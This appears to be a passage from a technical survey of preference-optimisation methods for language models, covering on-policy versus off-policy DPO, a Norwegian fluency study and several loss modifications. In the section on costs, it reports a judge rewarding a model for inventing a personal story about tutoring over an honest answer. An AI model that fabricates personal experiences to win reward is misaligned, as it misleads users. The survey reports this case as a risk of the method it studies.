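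The chosen responses in the original datasets lost probability under every method, including those that sampled fresh responses, although the fall was clearest in offline training. This likelihood displacement may be harmless for an online policy, because it no longer trains on those responses and may have shifted probability to better ones.

### The Norwegian fluency experiment

These comparisons measure overall preference, so a policy could gain on them while its language became less natural. Samuel and colleagues measured fluency directly. They compared three models with a common ancestor, the base version of Mistral Nemo 12B:

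- **On-policy reinforcement learning.** This model started from NorMistral 11B, which had received extra pretraining on Norwegian. One epoch of SFT on 1,000 English conversations taught it the chat format. It then learned from its own Norwegian responses to translated prompts from No Robots, an English instruction dataset.
- **SFT on translated text.** This model started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same prompts, together with machine translations of the dataset's answers. The translator was Tower-Plus 72B, the strongest of the five that the study compared.
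- **Mistral Nemo Instruct.** This is the developer's own multilingual chat model. It also served as the judge that graded the first model's responses during training.

The judge was given the original English answer to each prompt. Its instructions covered qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, but not fluency, so any advantage in fluency had to come from something other than a reward for fluent text.

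For the evaluation, each model answered 100 prompts by native speakers, chosen because their existing answers were long. This gave three pairs of responses per prompt, or 300 in total. Five native Norwegian speakers each read all 300 pairs in random order and recorded which response was more fluent or whether the two were equal. The work took each of them 15 to 20 hours. A model scored one point if more readers preferred its response and half a point for a tie:

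| Model | Against on-policy model | Against translated SFT | Against Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy model | – | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Translated SFT | 32.5% | – | 87.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 8.2% | 12.5% | – |

About a third of the comparisons between the two Norwegian models were ties, so the on-policy model's 67.5% means that it won roughly half the comparisons outright and lost about 16%. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about four points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Samuel and colleagues describe both models as very fluent and attribute most of the difference to occasional traces of translationese.

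The on-policy model was also far more fluent than its own judge. To see whether this was typical, they trained policies with eight different judges and scored the results with an automatic fluency model:

| Judge | Judge's fluency | Policy's fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 92.2 |
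| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 93.5 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.07. A judge has to recognise a better answer, but the policy never trains on the judge's own wording. All eight judges scored at least 86% on Norwegian reading comprehension, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a judge that understood the language poorly.

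The study compares reinforcement learning with SFT, so it doesn't test DPO on off-policy pairs. The two Norwegian models also differ in more than one way. One learned from both good and bad responses that it had generated itself, while the other learned only to imitate translated answers. Samuel and colleagues conclude that on-policy training is crucial, but avoiding translated text could account for much of the benefit. SFT on answers by native speakers would help separate the two effects, and DPO on translated pairs would show whether the result extends to preference optimisation on fixed data.

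Translation quality mattered. SFT on Tower-Plus translations gave an automatic fluency score of 85.7, compared with 68.2 for SFT on translations from the smallest translation model.

### On-policy training and forgetting

NorMistral learned fluent Norwegian during pretraining, so a later decline in fluency is a form of forgetting. In the SFT run on translated answers, fluency fell as training continued. In a reinforcement learning run with Mistral Large as the judge, the score rose from 87.5 to about 93 within 50 updates and stayed there. Samuel and colleagues attribute the low starting score to the English SFT, which had made the model more likely to answer in English.

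On-policy training did not fully undo the damage from earlier SFT. Reinforcement learning reached a score of 94.2 after one epoch of English SFT, but only 92.8 after four epochs. When the initial SFT used a translated version of the same 1,000 conversations, the final score was 91.0. These differences are small, but they suggest that even brief exposure to unnatural text can have a lasting effect.

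Research on Swedish provides similar evidence. In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, Kunz (2026) trained some models on Swedish from scratch and adapted others from English. Kunz tested them at various checkpoints with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which was idiomatic or grammatically acceptable. According to Samuel and colleagues, Kunz found that fine-tuning on machine-translated Swedish quickly reduced fluency. These tests show which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, but the model may write differently when it answers a question.

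The likely explanation is that on-policy updates reweight responses the model already tends to write. Raising the probability of one fluent sample over another does little to push the model away from fluent language. SFT on unfamiliar text raises the probability of every token in that text, including any unnatural phrasing. On-policy training can still cause forgetting if the judge favours responses that neglect an older skill.

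The evidence that on-policy training reduces forgetting is much weaker for DPO itself. Kim and colleagues tested their Llama models on six general benchmarks, including school mathematics and multiple-choice knowledge questions. The starting model averaged 68.7, compared with 70.2 after three rounds of on-policy DPO and 70.4 after three epochs on fixed data. Neither approach caused a measurable loss on these tests, which don't measure fluency.

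### When off-policy pairs work better

A model's own responses are familiar to it, but they may not be good. Sun and colleagues tested this trade-off by training three models for two rounds, with either on-policy or off-policy pairs in each. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback. The same preference model labelled all the pairs, so differences between judges can't explain the results. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

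| First round → second round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy only | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy only | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy → off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy → on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy → off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy → on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

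Llama, which had already received extensive post-training, did best with its own pairs in both rounds. Zephyr did best with off-policy pairs first and its own pairs second, finishing 14 points above the version that used only its own pairs. Phi-2 did slightly better with off-policy pairs throughout, although its scores changed by less than two points in any round. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B also did better with off-policy pairs.

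Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. A weak model first needs varied responses that show what the judge prefers. Once it can write reasonably good responses, it benefits more from high-quality ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama, which were less varied than UltraFeedback's but higher in quality. When training started from the SFT model, Llama's pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's raised it by 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, Llama's pairs added 8.6 points and UltraFeedback's added 3.0. Variety and quality changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

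They also offer a simple test for choosing the next source of pairs. A preference model compares the policy's responses with those in the off-policy dataset, and they recommend on-policy pairs if the policy's responses win more than half the comparisons. Llama's responses initially won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%, which meant on-policy pairs for Llama and off-policy pairs for the other two. This was the better source for all three models.

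It failed for Zephyr after a round of on-policy training. The policy won 58% of comparisons, yet training next on off-policy pairs produced a gain of 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for on-policy pairs. The recommended order can also fail with a different loss function. When Sun and colleagues used SLiC, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% after the off-policy round to 12.7% after the on-policy round.

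*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives more direct evidence about quality. Its experiments used a Llama 3.1 8B model after SFT, and several responses to each prompt were sorted by reward. On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst one, improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Varying the rejected response while always choosing the best one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

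Improving the chosen responses also widens the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so further experiments separated the two effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added seven to nine points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added about one point.

This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that pairs from a much better policy barely helped, but in their experiment the same strong policy wrote both responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the chosen responses could have strengths that the rejected ones lacked, which gave the model a difference to learn from.

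### Combining the two sources

Pairing a stronger source's chosen response with a rejected one from the current policy looks like a compromise, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that it behaves much like SFT on the chosen responses. When $\beta h$ is small, the factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ in the gradient weight is close to one half for every pair. The average downward push on the rejected responses is then proportional to

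$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The sum is zero because the probabilities add up to one, so raising some must lower others by the same total. To a first approximation, only the upward push on the chosen responses remains, and the next term acts as a KL penalty. This argument holds only if new rejected responses are sampled at every update, because the average is no longer zero once the policy differs from the one that generated them.

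The experimental results are consistent with the approximation. On UltraFeedback, this version of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses. On another dataset, the rates were 19.0% for DPO and 18.7% for SFT. So if the chosen responses contain translationese, pairing them with fluent responses from the policy would do little to stop the policy from learning it.

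Adding a small share of on-policy responses to an off-policy dataset had a larger effect. With good chosen responses, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share gave 39.2%. With poor chosen responses, a 10% share raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. With the good responses and a 10% share, the school mathematics score rose from 80.8 to 82.2, but the truthfulness score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. The paper kept to these modest shares because they are common in practice. It warns that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable, citing the report on Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models.

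For *InCo-DPO*, Wang and colleagues combined the sources within each response. Qwen2.5 72B wrote the first two to eight tokens and the policy completed the response. A few tokens can matter because they often determine how an answer begins and what approach it takes. The table compares this method with pairs written entirely by one model:

| Source of pairs | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma 2 9B, Arena-Hard |
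|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.9 | 35.1 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| The policy | 48.1 | 35.2 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen opening, policy continuation | 50.6 | 37.9 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

The combined responses were almost as typical of Gemma as its own samples (0.90 compared with 0.91 on the normalised measure described earlier), and their average reward was close to that of Qwen's responses. Openings longer than about ten tokens added little reward and made the text less typical of the policy. With ordinary DPO, training on complete Qwen responses rewritten by Gemma did no better than training on Gemma's own samples.

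Part of the improvement may come from tuning, because Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and opening lengths for their method but ran on-policy DPO with settings recommended in earlier research. However, the advantage recurred with two other sets of prompts and two other models writing the openings. All these experiments sampled from the starting model once, so they don't show whether borrowed openings would still help after several rounds of iterative DPO.

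### Costs of on-policy training

The most obvious drawback is the compute needed to generate responses. With 60,000 prompts and five samples for each, every round requires 300,000 new responses and 300,000 scores, although only 120,000 of the responses end up in pairs. Reinforcement learning also requires several models in memory at once. The Norwegian study needed the policy in training, a slightly older copy that generated the samples, the reference model and the judge, which used most of the hardware. Developers can avoid some of this work by using slightly old samples or keeping past samples in a buffer.

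The policy also depends more on its judge, because each round applies the same judge's preferences again. Kim and colleagues note that, even in their theory, the policy converges to what the judge prefers, whether or not people agree. They warn that repeated training on one automatic judge's labels can cause overfitting. The judge may also become less reliable. The smaller preference model used by Tang and colleagues became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the text that the preference model was trained on.

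In an example from Wang and colleagues, a judge rewarded a fabricated answer more than a truthful one. The prompt asked about a time when the model had made a difference to someone's life. On its own, Gemma answered that it was a language model without personal experiences, and this received a reward of 0.08. Given an opening from Qwen, Gemma invented a story about tutoring a girl in mathematics, and the reward rose to 0.23. Training on such a pair would teach the policy to invent personal experiences.

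The policy's abilities limit what it can learn in each round. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, five samples will include a correct solution only about 0.5% of the time. Iteration can gradually raise this limit, as the coverage theory predicts, but only if useful responses appear often enough to start the process. Zephyr's results suggest that a round of training on off-policy pairs can start it.

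## Changing the loss to limit drift

Sampling new responses takes a lot of compute, and some developers have only a fixed set of pairs, but they can still change the loss. The DPO loss depends only on the gap $h$, so it doesn't constrain either response's probability on its own. Many modifications therefore also hold another quantity steady, such as the probability of the chosen response or of the model's own earlier answers. Others give less weight to pairs that the policy would be unlikely to generate.

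### An SFT term on the chosen response

The simplest change adds an SFT loss on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, divide this term by the response's length and weight it by $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The added term grows whenever the chosen response loses probability, whatever happens to the rejected one. The table works through an invented pair of 100-token responses, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$:

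| State of the policy | Chosen log-prob. | Rejected log-prob. | $h$ | DPO loss | SFT term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 | −110 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 1.693 |
| Both fall | −130 | −170 | 30 | 0.049 | 1.30 | 1.349 |
| Both fall again | −160 | −230 | 60 | 0.002 | 1.60 | 1.602 |
| Only the rejected one falls | −100 | −140 | 30 | 0.049 | 1.00 | 1.049 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −90 | −130 | 30 | 0.049 | 0.90 | 0.949 |

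The DPO loss is the same for all three states with $h = 30$ and lower for the state in which both responses have fallen twice. With the SFT term added, the sum is lowest for the state in which the chosen response gained probability. But the first joint fall still reduces the sum, from 1.693 to 1.349, because the DPO loss drops by more than the SFT term rises. The second joint fall increases the sum because the DPO loss is already close to zero and can drop only slightly. The SFT term therefore limits likelihood displacement but does not rule it out.

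Pang and colleagues tested the term on reasoning problems. For the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. A program paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. The table shows test accuracy after one round of training on this benchmark and two others:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
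|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

Running SFT before DPO did not work as well as including the term in the loss. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less probable under DPO and more probable with the term, which fits the worked example. On MATH, their probability barely changed under DPO, yet the term still added 5.3 points. SFT alone achieved most of that gain, so the benefit there may come more from imitating correct solutions than from preventing displacement.

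These pairs suited the method well because the model had written nearly all the solutions itself and a program had checked the answers. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when other models wrote the responses.

### The SFT term as protection against over-optimisation

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the same kind of term from a worst-case argument. Preference labels reveal little about responses unlike those in the dataset, so many reward functions fit the labels equally well, and some of them give high rewards to bad responses. Liu and colleagues look for the policy that does best against an adversarial reward function, which has to fit the labels but otherwise gives the policy as little advantage as possible over a baseline $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

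$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r) + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big\}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the labels, and $\eta$ sets how much the worst case matters. Under certain conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places without changing the solution. For a fixed reward, the best policy is then the reweighted reference model from the derivation of DPO, and its reward minus the KL penalty comes to $\beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting the baseline's reward leaves

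$$\beta \log Z(x) - r(x,y') = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

The reference probability is constant during training, so the final loss is the DPO loss plus an SFT loss on the baseline's responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

They call this regularised preference optimisation (RPO), and in their experiments the baseline is the dataset's chosen responses.

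The SFT term can rule out bad policies that minimise the DPO loss. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the dataset contains a single pair in which A beats B. The DPO loss is lowest whenever B has zero probability, however the rest is divided, so a policy that picks A and C half the time each is optimal. With the SFT term added, the optimal policy always picks A. Changing $\beta$ wouldn't help, because for a single pair it changes the size of DPO's gradient but not its direction.

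The experimental gains were small. Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one of them on UltraFeedback, each with and without the term. The chosen responses kept a notably higher probability with the term. On 150 held-out prompts, GPT-4 preferred the RPO model to the DPO model 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other, with a sampling error of about four points. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% and from 15.4% to 15.5%. Liu and colleagues set $\eta$ to only 0.005. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no division by length, the first joint fall in the worked example would add only 0.015 to the loss, compared with 0.30 under the weighting that Pang and colleagues used.

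### What the SFT term teaches

The SFT term raises the probability of the chosen text, including its defects. The policy learns translationese if a translation system wrote that text, or GPT-4's habits if GPT-4 wrote it. The term can therefore stop the policy from collapsing but still make its writing less natural.

The risk is greatest for defects that both responses share. Suppose a developer translates an English preference dataset, and the same awkward phrase appears in both responses to a prompt. DPO raises the phrase's probability in one response and lowers it in the other, and the two effects roughly cancel. The SFT term only raises it, so adding that term can teach the model a fault that DPO alone would have barely affected. Likewise, in the three-response example, A receives all the probability whether or not it reads naturally.

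Neither Pang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured fluency. The closest evidence is from the Norwegian study, where fluency fell during SFT on translated answers. That run used SFT alone, so it doesn't show how much damage a small SFT term would do alongside DPO. The theory behind RPO also allows other baselines, and Liu and colleagues mention the initial model's own responses as one option. These would avoid importing another system's style but would also teach less.

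The SFT term doesn't compensate for poorly chosen rejected responses either. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthetic Data Strategies for Domain-Specific Generative Retrieval*, used DPO with an SFT term to train a model that finds documents by generating their identifiers. Training helped when the rejected documents were ones the model had wrongly ranked above the correct one, but randomly selected documents could make retrieval worse.

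### Making displacement more expensive

Another approach changes the gap itself, so that a fall in the chosen response's probability costs more than an equal fall in the rejected response's probability saves. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty when the chosen response drops below its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta h - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

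Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - f\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

One way to compare these losses is to ask how far the rejected response's log-probability must fall to make up for a fall of 1 in the chosen response's. The SFT rows use the settings from the worked example, and the DPO-Positive row applies once the chosen response is below its reference probability:

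| Loss | Fall needed in the rejected response |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 1.05 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 2 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 6 |
| DPO with SFT term, at $h = 0$ | 1.2 |
| DPO with SFT term, at $h = 30$ | 3.1 |
| DPO with SFT term, at $h = 60$ | 41 |

Under any of these losses, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can still both fall if the rejected response's falls fast enough. The SFT term is outside the sigmoid, so its gradient doesn't fade as the policy learns to rank the pair, and the term becomes relatively stronger during training. DPO-Positive's penalty is inside the sigmoid, so it fades along with the rest of the loss.

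Yang and colleagues prove that DPO-Shift involves a trade-off. After one update from the same starting point, its effect on the chosen response's log-probability, compared with DPO, is proportional to

$$(1-f)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's, so a weaker push on the rejected response helps. This was the case for 71% of the UltraFeedback test pairs checked. For 82% of the pairs, the weaker push also slowed the growth of the gap between the two probabilities. A small $f$ therefore protects the chosen response's probability, but the model learns less about which response is better.

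The benchmark results reflect this trade-off. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, a Llama 3 8B model scored 6.51 after ordinary DPO, 6.12 with $f = 0.5$ and 6.74 with $f = 0.9$. But it scored 6.44 with $f = 0.95$, so the trend is noisy. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, including some that changed $f$ during training. Seven of them beat DPO on the Llama model and three on a Qwen model. Picking the best of 16 would probably produce some improvement by chance.

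Held-out chosen responses also had a perplexity of 4.5 under DPO-Shift, compared with 19.0 under DPO. This confirms that the loss works as designed, but this perplexity doesn't measure how fluently the policy writes. In a separate comparison, DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge's instructions rewarded answers similar to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that stays near the chosen responses.

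Degraded text is rarely observed directly, but it appeared when $f$ was set above 1. With $f = 1.05$, the loss favours lowering both probabilities by the same amount, and the Llama model quickly began to produce unreadable responses.

### Stronger regularisation

Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes how the objective measures distance from the reference model. Alongside the KL divergence, it penalises the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the square of the probability ratio $z = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Repeating the derivation of DPO with both penalties replaces each log-ratio with a new function:

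$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi^2} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\phi(z^+) - \beta\,\phi(z^-)\big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The extra $z$ penalises large increases in probability much more heavily. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and a response's reward is 3, measured from the baseline that makes the two sides of the formula equal. With the KL penalty alone, $\log z = 30$ at the optimum, so the response's probability rises by a factor of about ten trillion. With both penalties, $z + \log z = 30$, so it rises only 27-fold.

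For responses that lose probability, $z$ is close to zero and $\phi(z)$ is almost the same as $\log z$. In the worked example, the chosen and rejected log-ratios fall to −30 and −60, so the loss is practically identical to DPO's. The penalty therefore limits excessive confidence in a chosen response, but does not directly prevent both responses from losing probability.

Its theoretical advantage concerns coverage. Barla and colleagues measure how well a dataset covers a policy $\pi^*$ by averaging over prompts the quantity

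$$\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses. In the three-response example, A and B each make up half the data and C never appears. The quantity is 2 for a policy that always picks A and infinite for one that always picks C. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst policy, so it is empty here. The guarantees for chi-squared optimisation and for RPO depend only on the policy that training hopes to match.

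The guarantee for chi-squared optimisation assumes that the reference model generated the data. Barla and colleagues point out that this is false for UltraFeedback, and that developers often can't look up the probabilities a proprietary model assigned to its responses. Their similar objection to RPO seems weaker, because the SFT term needs only samples from its baseline, which the dataset supplies.

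Their own method, PEPO, avoids the assumption by training several policies on separate parts of the dataset. Each policy is a lightweight adapter on the same base model and uses a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. To generate text, the method gives each response the lowest probability that any of the $L$ policies assigns to it, apart from a correction for each prompt, and rescales:

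$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y \mid x) \propto \min_{\ell = 1,\dots,L} \pi_\ell(y \mid x)$$

A version that needs less compute combines the policies token by token, scoring each token by the lowest probability any policy gives it. If three policies give one token probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.01, its score is 0.01. A token with probabilities of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.22 scores 0.20 and becomes the more likely choice. An odd continuation that one policy has come to favour therefore scores low unless the others favour it too.

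Barla and colleagues compared the methods on UltraFeedback by their win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, taking each method's best epoch:

| Model | PEPO | Chi-squared | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. With enough policies, PEPO's win rate also levelled off over several epochs, while DPO's fell. Two or three policies were enough for these models, and adding more eventually hurt performance because each policy was trained on less data.

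The method makes generation slower and doesn't produce a single set of weights that a developer could train further. Its proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, where each probability can vary separately. Splitting the data also can't remove a bias that runs through all of it. If GPT-4's stock phrases distinguish the chosen responses in every part, all the policies will learn them and the minimum will stay high.

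### Anchoring the model's own answers

Base-anchored preference optimisation protects text that appears in neither response. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *BAPO*, have the reference model answer each training prompt once, and penalise the policy if this answer, $y_b$, becomes less probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BAPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

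The penalty is zero if the answer keeps or gains probability. Unlike the SFT term, it never pushes the policy towards another system's wording.

Lee and colleagues studied personalisation, in which training adapts a model to one user's taste, such as concise or friendly answers. They trained Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, separately for each of six styles and averaged the results. The first three columns show accuracy on question-answering benchmarks, and the fourth comes from an alignment test of honesty. The last shows how often the policy ranked held-out pairs correctly:

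| Method | PIQA | Social IQA | Science QA | Honesty | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.0 | 72.0 | 79.8 | 80.3 | – |
| DPO | 77.0 | 69.7 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 93.2 |
| IPO | 62.9 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 68.0 | 89.6 |
| DPO-Positive | 76.1 | 70.8 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 92.2 |
| BAPO | 78.0 | 71.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 | 97.8 |

DPO caused modest forgetting, and the anchor prevented most of it and improved the ranking of preference pairs. DPO-Positive did better than DPO on three of the four older skills. IPO's collapse is surprising because its loss has a finite target, and unsuitable settings may have caused it rather than the loss itself.

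Increasing $\lambda$ helped at first and then made little difference. The anchor barely helped Gemma 2B, whose average alignment score fell from 67.4 to 63.9 after DPO on the style data without the anchor and to 64.2 with it. None of these tests measures fluency, although keeping the model close to its own answers is a plausible way to protect it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor also preserves the starting model's biases and can work against a preference that conflicts with the original answer.

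### Weighting mismatched pairs

The methods so far treat familiar and unfamiliar pairs alike. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), from Zhou and colleagues, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by two weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,w(x,y^+)\,w(x,y^-)\,\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

The weighting imitates a hypothetical process in which the current policy keeps generating pairs and a developer keeps only those already in the dataset. Each pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities. The probabilities of whole responses are too small and variable to use directly, so $w$ is the normalised per-token measure described earlier, which is near 1 for text typical of the model. A pair whose responses both score 0.60 would get a weight of 0.36. Training recomputes the weights as the policy changes but treats them as constants in each update, so the policy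 can't reduce the loss by making a pair less probable.

Zhou and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with five random seeds each. WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Scores on MT-Bench hardly changed. When the training data also included the models' own responses, Llama's gain shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6, as one would expect if the weights mainly correct for off-policy text. But Mistral's gain rose slightly, from 3.8 points to 4.1.

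*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO's weight is not a true correction, which would divide the response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the model that generated it. WPO omits the denominator, which is correct only if the generating model was equally likely to produce every response. The paper nevertheless found that WPO consistently improved on DPO. The heuristic is also more practical because it doesn't need the generating model's probabilities.

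WPO gives a pair less weight as its rejected response becomes improbable, which weakens the downward push that causes squeezing. But the weight also shrinks when the chosen response becomes less probable, and nothing pushes that response's probability back up. WPO can also give too little weight to the most informative pairs, since a response that contains something new to the policy may be improbable for that reason.

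Zhu and colleagues base their weights on similarity to the target distribution instead of to the policy. Their method, DoRA, puts these weights inside a robust loss:

$$\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{\tilde h\,\ell}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\tilde h$ is its weight from the classifiers described earlier, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the worst examples dominate. With $\lambda = 1$ and equal weights of 1, an example with a loss of 2 has 4.5 times the influence of one with a loss of 0.5. The extra influence is useful if the harder example represents a neglected kind of response, but harmful if its label is wrong. Cutting the harder example's weight to 0.25 reduces its influence to a quarter of the easier one's.

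An ablation separated the two parts. Zhu and colleagues trained a Mistral model on dialogues with three losses that learn from four responses at a time, and measured how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to the dataset's:

| Loss | Unmodified | Robust loss only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| RRHF | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| LIRE | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |

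With LIRE, the robust loss reduced performance when used alone but improved it when combined with the weights. The full method's advantage was less clear for ordinary DPO on pairs. DoRA raised the Mistral model's win rate from 74.8% to 75.4%, while Robust DPO, a loss designed to handle wrong labels, reached 77.8%. With Llama, DoRA reached 75.4%, compared with 74.2% for Robust DPO and 72.9% for DPO. Most of these figures have a reported spread of one to two points.

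### Learning from reward scores instead of labels

Reward-model distillation, the method that Fisch and colleagues propose alongside their proof that DPO's gap diverges, deals with the missing finite target. It trains the policy to reproduce the difference between two reward-model scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} = \big(\beta h - [\,r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\,]\big)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose scores differ by 3 has a target of $h = 30$, and a pair whose scores differ by 0.2 has a target of 2. IPO gives both pairs the same target, and DPO has no finite target. Distillation suits synthetic data because many pipelines already compute these scores and discard them after choosing a winner.

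The method is only as reliable as the reward model. Fisch and colleagues therefore also propose using several reward models and optimising for the least favourable one, and Barla and colleagues cite their experiments as evidence that such ensembles reduce over-optimisation. The loss still depends only on $h$, so it can reach zero while both responses lose probability. A developer worried about displacement would need to add one of the terms above.

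### Use in practice and comparisons between losses

The SFT term has the clearest record of practical use. *AIPO* (2024) adds it to iterative training and cites Meta's report on the Llama 3 models as a precedent. Its preference loss improved performance without the term while both log-probabilities fell, but *AIPO* includes the term as a precaution against rapid changes in the policy's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a setting for combining the two losses with equal weights in TRL, an open-source training library.

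Researchers disagree about how much the choice of loss matters. Yang and colleagues left other variants out of their DPO-Shift experiments partly because earlier work had found that many show no clear advantage over DPO. In the WPO results, for example, SimPO, which has no reference model, reached 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with Mistral, compared with 20.6% for DPO. The gaps between PEPO, chi-squared optimisation and DPO with an SFT term are much larger.

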